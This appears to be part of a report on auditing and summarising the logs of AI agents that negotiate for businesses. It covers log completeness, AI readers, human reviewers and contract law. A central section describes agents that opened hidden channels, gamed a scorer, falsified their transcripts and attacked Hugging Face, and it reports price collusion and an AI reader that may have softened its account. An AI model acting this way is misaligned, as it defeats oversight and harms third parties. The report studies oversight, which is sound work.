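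Developers of recorders tend to be open about not guaranteeing a complete log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a system that protects recorded events from changes, but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

A company can make its log more complete by blocking an agent's other connections, so that every message has to pass through a recorder. It then has to think of everything that could carry a message, including shared documents and product listings. Agents find other routes, as OpenAI's agents did with their secret message board.

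The buyer may not learn what it wants to know even from a complete log. If the supplier's agent wrote that steel costs had risen, a signed log proves that it made the claim but not that the claim is true. Some entries may also be unintelligible to a later reader, such as an agreement on "the usual B terms, as in March" between two agents that have dealt with each other before. A2A lets a message contain a link in place of a file, so a log that saves only the link may lead to a document that the supplier has since replaced. The log should keep a copy of the document, or at least its hash.

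### Coordination that leaves no message

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which competing sellers of the same product each choose a price. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In the basic theory, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so the sellers undercut one another until the price is close to 10.

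When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding in the first round, when one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. A complete log would have contained that agreement. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic also calls this collusion, but its account gives neither the prices nor the number of runs. The prices matter because sellers in fierce competition would also end up with matching prices, just above 10. Matching prices are harmful only if they are well above cost.

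A listings board could keep prices high even if the selling agents never message each other. Suppose four sellers charge 15, make a profit of 5 on each sale, and divide 100 sales equally, so each earns 25 × 5 = 125. If one cuts its price to 14, and the others see the cut on the board and match it before any customer switches, the first seller still makes 25 sales but earns only 25 × 4 = 100. Once the agents have learned this, none of them has a reason to cut its price.

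Agents may also arrive at similar prices because they run on the same model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a software project at the same time picked the same name for their branch, a working copy of the code.

A buyer that requests quotes in such a market would have a complete and truthful log showing four quotes of 15. A market where the parts really cost nearly 15 to supply would produce the same log. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare the quotes with the sellers' costs or with prices elsewhere, and that information isn't in the log of any one negotiation.

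### What a log costs

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping an audit log, at least for text. A negotiation of forty 150-word messages takes up about 36 kilobytes, so 10,000 negotiations would need about 360 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Attachments and tool results can take up far more. Chan and colleagues list logging only samples or high-level summaries of what an agent did as an option for saving space, but this defeats the purpose for a principal who wants to check a summary.

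Loss of privacy is a more serious problem. A full log of the supplier deal contains the buyer's maximum price and a rival's price, and logs of consumers' agents may contain passport numbers and home addresses. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, records about agents become records about their users, which governments or deployers could misuse. They suggest collecting more detail where the risks are higher and giving each reader only the access they need. When they wrote, some cloud providers already promised business customers not to log a model's inputs or outputs. A company that buys such a service has to keep its own log.

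Deleting old records protects privacy but can destroy evidence too early. If the agents closed the supplier deal in February and the buyer erases transcripts after six months, the text will be gone when the second order arrives on 15 September. A better rule would start the six months when the last obligation ends. Deletion also needn't break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* keeps a hash of each entry's content and later erases only the encrypted content. The buyer can then no longer read message 28, but can still check a copy from the supplier against the hash.

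A hash can leak the contents of a log entry. A competitor who suspects that an entry reads "Our limit is" followed by a price could hash that sentence with every price from $1 to $100 and look for a match. The log's operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

Trade secrets limit what the two sides will share. The supplier won't show the buyer its agent's instructions, which may include its lowest price. Each company can keep a private log of its own agent's instructions and tool calls, and share only the signed messages. In a dispute, a Merkle tree lets either side reveal a single message to an outsider and keep the rest confidential. But if the supplier offered free shipping in message 12 and withdrew the offer in message 20, the buyer could reveal only message 12, with a valid signature and inclusion proof. An outsider would need to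 see the later messages to know that the offer no longer stood.

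## Can another AI read the record for the principal?

A buyer who never opens the complete log could have a second AI model, which took no part in the negotiation, read it and write the summary. For the supplier deal, this takes a single request, because 40 messages fit easily into a model's context window. A company with thousands of deals, or with agents that work for days, has records too long for a model to read at once. AI readers can still make those records usable, but a person will struggle to catch the AI readers' mistakes. Three investigators faced this problem in August 2026, when they had to rely on AI to read more than a thousand transcripts of misbehaving agents.

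### How a long record becomes a short one

The usual method is hierarchical summarisation. Software splits the record into parts that each fit in a model's context window, and a model summarises each part. The model then summarises groups of those summaries and repeats this until one short text remains.

Suppose a record has 10 million tokens, the model reads 100,000 at a time, and each summary has 2,000. The first pass produces 100 summaries, or 200,000 tokens. The second pass turns these into two summaries, and the third combines them into one text of about 1,500 words. For a record of *N* tokens, a window of *w* and summaries of *s*, the number of passes is

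log(*N*/*s*) / log(*w*/*s*), rounded up.

A record ten times as long would still need only three passes, so length alone is not much of an obstacle.

OpenAI used this method in 2021 to summarise whole books with a version of GPT-3, which could read only a few pages at a time. People who had read the books gave about 5% of the summaries a score of 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries written by people. Current models are far better, but the method still has the advantage that a reader can trace a statement in the final summary back through the intermediate summaries to the passage it came from.

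If the first pass drops the July cancellation date, later passes can't restore it, just as with compaction. But here the full record still exists, so the software can run again with better instructions. A general instruction to summarise is risky for a negotiation because the model has to guess which details matter. It is safer to have the model check every part for specific things, such as new commitments, deadlines and disclosures of private information, and flag each one with its message number.

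The buyer's summary could then read "We owe $20,500 for a second order unless we cancel by 17 July (messages 28 and 31)". The buyer can check that in a minute by opening the two messages. Links make a false statement easy to disprove, but they don't help the buyer find a commitment that the AI reader never flagged.

In 2025, Anthropic used hierarchical summarisation to monitor how customers used Claude to operate computers. A model summarised each interaction, then summarised those summaries to show patterns of use, and staff reviewed the worrying ones. This can expose misuse that is invisible in any single interaction, such as thousands of clicks on advertisements that may come from a fraudulent "click farm". A buyer has a similar problem if its agents reveal their price ceiling to the same supplier in 200 separate deals. If the buyer reviews each deal separately, it may see only slips and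 miss the reason that supplier never offers a discount.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recommends analysing transcripts of agent tests rather than relying on scores alone. A score shows that an agent failed, but the transcript can show whether it lacked the skill, refused the task or had a broken tool. Similarly, the price of a deal shows the outcome but not why the agents reached it.

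### How a separate reader differs from the agent

A separate AI reader has no conduct of its own to defend. It can also read the full record, while the agent may have only a compacted version. If the buyer's software saved the agent's private reasoning, the reader can use that too, and may be able to tell a mistake from a cover-up.

But a reader built on the same model may overlook the same things as the agent. Suppose the agent's report omits an important clause 20% of the time and the reader misses it 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of deals. If the reader misses only clauses that the agent also missed, both miss it in 10% of deals. The reader is still worth having, but it leaves five times as many omissions as a buyer who assumed independent errors might expect.

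AI readers can also accept claims too readily, like the AI adjudicator that accepted most of the coding agents' unsupported claims. And because they read the counterparty's messages, a message that fooled the negotiating agent by imitating a system instruction might fool them too.

Even a good AI reader has difficulty with rare problems. Suppose 50 deals in 10,000 contain a serious problem, and the reader flags 90% of those and 3% of the sound deals. It will flag 45 real problems and about 299 false ones, so only about one flag in eight will be correct. It will also miss five bad deals, and someone who read 200 unflagged deals at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of them.

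### The message board

The best recent evidence about AI readers comes from an incident at OpenAI, although it wasn't a negotiation and all the agents belonged to one company. The agents exchanged a huge number of unsupervised messages, and people could make sense of them afterwards only with the help of AI.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security test, starting on 7 July 2026. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which the test's developers had not intended. Many agents therefore had an impossible task and began looking for ways to cheat.

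OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all used the same internal store of software packages. Late on 8 July, one agent realised it could leave messages there and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly, so they spent the next days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts,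 so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to learn more about the scorer. Many recognised that this was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. A scan of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did.

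Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### How three people read 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and was on contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

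They had two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The other was a set of about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning and often ran to many millions of tokens each. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 195,000 hours to read them all, nearly a century of full-time work.

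The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They ran twelve "sweeps" over the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deleting messages or deceiving people. A sweep worked like this:

1. Sol read each transcript one context window at a time and listed the entries that showed the behaviour.
2. For each entry, it explained the context, gave a category where one applied, and rated the importance from 1 to 5 with a reason.
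3. Another Sol agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and looked through some of the transcripts they came from.
4. That agent wrote up how common and how serious the behaviour was, with the most notable examples.

The investigators then checked as many examples as they could by hand.

Many of the messages made little sense alone. The first one on the board, for instance, was a request for ideas because a bug had "no consumer". To recover the context, the investigators had Sol pick out the five most important messages an agent wrote and the ten most important it read in each window, then matched writers with readers. A reader of negotiations would need to do something similar to understand a message such as "Same again in September?"

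The investigators could check some of the AI's work against known answers. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the analysis agents estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When the investigators hid known times and had the method predict them, about 139,000 predictions had a median error of 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test is weighted towards stretches with many known times, as Wijk and colleagues point out, but it gives good reason to trust most of the timeline.

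Their findings about motive are less certain. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Sol analysed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that around 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, while roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators concluded that the scorer was the primary motive, but they say that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. This correction to OpenAI's first account is therefore likely but not certain.

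Reading at this scale is expensive, but reading an ordinary negotiation would cost far less. At three million tokens per transcript, $400,000 comes to about 10 cents per 1,000 tokens. That covers a dozen sweeps and much other analysis. Reading the 8,000-token supplier deal as intensively would cost about 82 cents, and reading 10,000 such deals would cost about $8,200.

### What the AI readers got wrong

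The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. Sol had made an unreadable record shorter, but the three investigators still didn't have time to read much of what several sweeps produced, including those on joint projects and on how the agents organised their teams.

The AI analysis also contained errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early graph. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified their records, which the investigators discovered only through later analysis. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten hits, at least four of them false.

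More worryingly, Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote up this episode didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the case, it made the account worse by replying that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

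The investigators warn that Sol may also have misled them deliberately. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the model was partly reading about its own conduct. The investigators caught no lies but are not confident they would have noticed them. They think the summaries may have made the agents look too well-meaning or too impressive. A model from another developer would not have been reading about copies of itself, but it could have shared other blind spots with Sol.

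The investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors and written more useful accounts. But nobody could have read the transcripts in six days, so the realistic alternative was to leave nearly all of them unread.

### Records that the agents had falsified

Some agents also made their transcripts misrepresent what had happened. Greenblatt (2026) puts the number at more than 96 transcripts, or over 7% of the set, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report.

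The 7% figure is the share of transcripts with at least one falsified entry, not the share of all entries that were false. A transcript could contain a few such entries among thousands of accurate ones. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They found no case in which an agent had changed an earlier entry in the real transcript, though some agents tried.

The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the sweep missed at least one agent that investigators knew had falsified entries, and more skilful falsification would be harder to detect. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%.

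An independent record of what the agents' computers did might have exposed these entries, but a hash chain would not have, because the entries were already false when the software recorded them.

In the cases investigators saw, the agents tried to fool the automated scorer, not a person. They tampered because they expected an AI to read their transcripts, even though no such reader existed. A company that has an AI review its agents' negotiations should therefore consider that the agents may learn about the review and tailor their messages to it. The incident doesn't show how likely that is, since these agents were under unusual pressure from impossible tasks and ran with reduced safeguards.

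### The transcripts that were missing at first

An AI reader can summarise only the records it receives. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, they took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack from the board and searched their set for the agents that had written them, but found only three of those agents. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, found the writers of 25%, and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

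By then the investigators had sent OpenAI an expanded draft of their report. They noted the gap in the draft but couldn't describe what the missing transcripts contained. OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. The investigators repeated their test with 100 random messages. Sol traced 93 of them to the exact action that had produced each one, identified the likely writer of another six, and failed on one. The investigators concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They learned only at this stage that agents had successfully falsified entries.

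An accurate summary of the first 285 transcripts could still have left out most of the incident. A buyer can check for missing messages by picking a few at random from the supplier's copy of a negotiation and confirming that its own AI reader received them.

### What outside investigators need

Shortly before the investigation, METR had proposed that AI companies track incidents of this kind and let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder lists the access that METR wants for such inquiries, and the three investigators got only part of it:

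| Access that METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Nearly complete transcripts for 7 to 13 July, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |
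| For deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |

METR accepts that an investigation with all of this could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI instead limited this one to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' private reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

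OpenAI published its own account on the same day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, and says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its models used unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared systems and acted against the goals of their tasks.

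OpenAI's account also covers events that the outsiders could not examine, some of them unflattering. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. These admissions make the account more credible, but OpenAI is still reporting on its own conduct. The three investigators did not see the account before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

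Critics thought three people were too few and asked why the period under review left out later days, when agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. They also objected to the use of Sol, because relying on a participant to describe the incident would fail if the models were conspiring. Some denied that the investigation was independent, since OpenAI could remove passages and METR needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. They wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as air crash investigators, by law if necessary.

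To its credit, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them much fuller data each time. In his summary, Greenblatt praises this as an excellent precedent. But the investigators admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The objections about scope apply most strongly to any claim about why the agents behaved as they did, which the investigation wasn't allowed to study. Its account of what happened between 7 and 13 July is better supported because the investigators could check the transcripts against the message board, although OpenAI supplied both records.

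## What do people notice when they review an agent's work afterwards?

When an AI reader flags the right messages, a person still has to decide whether anything is wrong. People often miss mistakes if the outcome looks acceptable, and they tend to feel sure of their judgment when they do. Most of the evidence about deals between agents comes from one experiment. The remaining evidence is about people who checked agents' code or web searches.

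### A market without consultation

Anthropic ran Project Deal in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. One employee wanted an agent that bargained in the style of an exasperated cowboy. The answers became the agents' instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend.

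The agents then traded in four markets at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Once bargaining began, the agents never consulted their principals, even for consent to a deal. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way outside an experiment. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to swap the goods.

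Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare the prices the two models negotiated for the same item. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences given the median price of $12. One person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The participants' ratings did not reflect this gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

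### Why the price gap was hard to see

Someone who learns that their broken bike sold for $38 has no obvious reason to complain, because they don't know that another agent would have got $65. They couldn't learn this from the transcript, which records only what their own agent achieved. Participants with Opus also closed about two more deals each than those with Haiku, and a reviewer can't inspect deals an agent failed to make. A company would have to compare results across many negotiations to find either problem.

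In its survey, Anthropic asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the result Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time (p = 0.345), so the ranking doesn't establish either a preference for Opus or indifference. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to choose the same model for the result to be statistically significant.

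The 11 people who preferred Haiku's result may have noticed the price gap. They were ranking bundles of goods, and a person can sensibly prefer a bundle with something they really wanted to one that saved them a few dollars. The fairness ratings are therefore better evidence that people missed the price gap than the ranking is.

All the participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading cheap belongings with colleagues. Sixty-one of the 69 started the survey, and 52 finished it. They judged the results of the deals rather than summaries written by their agents, so the experiment can't show how well people detect a misleading summary. They were more like principals who receive an accurate list of purchases and prices.

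Such a list is enough to expose some mistakes. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He could have spotted the mistake from a single line, but an outside reviewer who didn't know about the first snowboard could have read the whole log and missed it. Other problems don't appear on the list. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one of them blamed a delay on being busy moving house. Anthropic suspects the agent invented such details because it was playing the part of a person online. The outing went ahead, so neither principal had a reason to read the messages.

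### Why a good result discourages inspection

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations instead of looking for other evidence. It often occurs with complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because it has worked well so far. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can therefore be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. A buyer whose agent has made 50 good deals is unlikely to open the transcript of the next one.

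A good result also makes further checking seem unnecessary. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers paid close attention while the agent planned its work, but less once it began producing large amounts of text. When the new Excel file looked right, they left the code as it was. The only engineer who investigated further had noticed inconsistencies in the output.

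Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. A sample of four can illustrate a habit but is too small to show how common it is, and an engineer may not need to remember the number of functions. Still, the researchers offer a plausible explanation, that people start with the easiest check that could confirm the task is done and look deeper only if it fails.

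The easiest check is usually to look at the outcome, but some mistakes leave the outcome looking fine. Passi and Singh describe one from a biology laboratory, where an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

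With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer. Similarly, a price of $41 looks good against a $45 ceiling whether the buyer's agent compared five suppliers or asked only one. The buyer could ask the agent how it chose, but Passi and Singh warn that an agent's explanation can be coherent but wrong.

### Checks that couldn't find the mistake

People who check an agent's work can still miss a mistake because they check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's six programs were correct, two had mistakes that the supplied tests caught, and two had mistakes that the tests didn't catch. The researchers explained in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

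Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all:

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
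| Produced evidence that exposed the mistake | 35 |
| Recognised the mistake | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the mistake without completing all these steps. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, consists mostly of people who made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. The supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

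A reviewer of the parts deal could make the same kind of error. If they checked the price, quantity and delivery date against the transcript, they would confirm everything in the one-sentence report. They would find the repeat order only if they looked for something that isn't in the report, for instance by asking what else the company will owe after March.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the mistake, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed the mistake than their confidence was. These ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed it and 3.49 when they didn't. A manager might therefore learn more by asking reviewers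 what they checked than by asking how sure they are.

Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between success and experience with AI agents. If this holds for negotiations, an experienced purchasing officer would make a better reviewer than someone whose experience is mainly with agents.

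The researchers also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task since the failure. This is consistent with complacency, though the second group had only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

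More general feedback may have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could explain some of the rise. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall 39% is a poor basis for estimating how often people would miss a clause in a contract.

### More confidence without more accuracy

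*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, of 12 people each, on how to show more clearly what a web-browsing agent did. In the first, people had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find one, and only three of the people affected noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent's record that it had put three items in the cart, when the cart held two.

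In the second study, the researchers compared three ways of presenting a finished task. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with links to evidence in the text, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The three displays came with different tasks, which may account for part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this because each step may look sensible in outline even if the agent carried it out badly.

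The third study tested an improved version of the list, with ticks beside completed requirements and links to the agent's full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

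Accuracy improved by two correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display therefore didn't help them catch more errors, and its advantage came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old one. The increase in overall confidence could easily be due to chance in a study this small. The evidence that confidence increased when participants accepted a wrong answer is slightly stronger, but the 95% confidence interval for that increase only just excludes zero.

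The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Participants also tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A summary with links to messages carries a similar risk, because a buyer who opens two links and finds that both support the summary may feel surer that there is no third clause.

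Participants found the list of assumptions useful. For example, it could show that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, where the aquarium is. A negotiating agent could also report "I assumed we will need another 500 units in September", and the buyer could quickly correct it if it was wrong. But an agent can only list the assumptions it recognises it has made.

### How professionals save attention

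Experienced users know they can't read everything, so they look for substitutes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own employer, Microsoft. The developers used four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. A buyer could use each of them on a negotiation:

| Developers' shortcut | A buyer's version | When it fails |
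|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of its work | Assume it collected three quotes because it planned to | It stopped after one |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Check that the price is below the ceiling | The expensive term isn't the price |
| Skim for anything odd | Look for unusual figures in the summary | The summary omits the problem |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accept its reading of a shipping clause | It misread the clause |

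The first shortcut works only if agents follow their plans, and one of the developers had learned that an agent can forget an important technical decision and make a different one hours later. The fourth is weak because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

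Some developers gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers. That helps only if the agents don't share a blind spot.

Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute these shortcuts to bounded rationality rather than laziness. Bounded rationality means that people with limited time and information settle for a decision that is good enough. The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

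Reading everything can take an unreasonable amount of time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 29 minutes to read them, possibly longer than it would take to answer the question. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main benefit of an agent, which is that it works alone.

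*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch errors. The studies of reviewers support that premise, but they don't show that live supervision works better. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, perhaps because the tasks they assigned were small. Passi and Singh consider live monitoring even harder than later review, because the user has to make sense of the same mass of detail before the agent moves on.

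They also warn against making someone responsible for oversight without giving them the means to do it. Such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A clerk with 30 seconds to approve each deal would be in that position.

### When selective reading makes sense

Reading a transcript is worthwhile if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of reading. Let *p* be the probability that a deal contains a serious problem, *d* the chance that the reader notices it, *L* the loss the reader could still prevent, and *c* the cost of reading. The reader should open the transcript when

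*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The 40 messages in the supplier deal contain about 6,000 words. Reading them takes 24 minutes, which costs $24 if the reader's time is worth $60 an hour. Missing the cancellation date could cost the buyer $8,500. If a reader has a 40% chance of noticing the date, reading the messages saves more than it costs, on average, when more than about one deal in 140 contains a problem this expensive (24 / (0.4 × 8,500) ≈ 0.7%). In a typical Project Deal trade, the weaker agent cost its principal about $2.50, so a $24 review would cost far more than it could save.

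Skipping transcripts is therefore sensible when the possible loss is small, when the principal can easily undo the deal, or when a quicker check, such as searching the transcript for future payments and cancellation dates, would reveal the problems that matter. It makes less sense to skip a transcript because the last ten deals seemed to go well, unless someone examined them closely enough to know. Otherwise the company has no good estimate of *p*, because those deals may have had problems that nobody looked for.

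Reviewers also shouldn't choose which transcripts to read by whether the summary looks suspicious, since a summary that omits an important term can look normal. It's better to choose by the size of the deal, the length of the commitment and whether the supplier is new, provided the company doesn't take those facts from the summary either. Suppose the parts buyer reads the transcript of every deal worth more than $25,000. Its agent reports that this one is worth $20,500, so nobody opens the transcript. The repeat order brings the total to $41,000, but the company would know that only if it calculated the total from the terms in the log.

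## Is a principal bound by terms the summary left out?

A principal is usually bound by terms the summary left out. If the supplier deal ended up in a US court, the buyer would probably have to honour the repeat order or pay damages, even though nobody at the company had heard of it. The contract is whatever the two agents agreed. The buyer's agent wrote the summary for the buyer alone, so a gap in it is normally the buyer's problem, not the supplier's. The buyer has a better chance of getting out of the order if its agent had no authority to place it, or if the supplier knew that something had gone wrong.

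No court appears to have decided whether a principal is bound by terms that an AI agent agreed to but left out of its summary. Lawyers would have to work from statutes on automated contracts, cases about simpler software and, to a lesser extent, the rules for human agents.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

The main American rules are in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that each state can enact. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a blog post by the law firm Proskauer.

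Suppose both companies are in Minnesota, where section 14 of the Act is state law. It lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*). West Virginia's statute has the same wording (West Virginia Legislature, *Automated transaction*). An electronic agent is any program that starts or answers transactions without a person reviewing each step, so the buyer's AI is one. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act has a similar effect on interstate trade, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the company.

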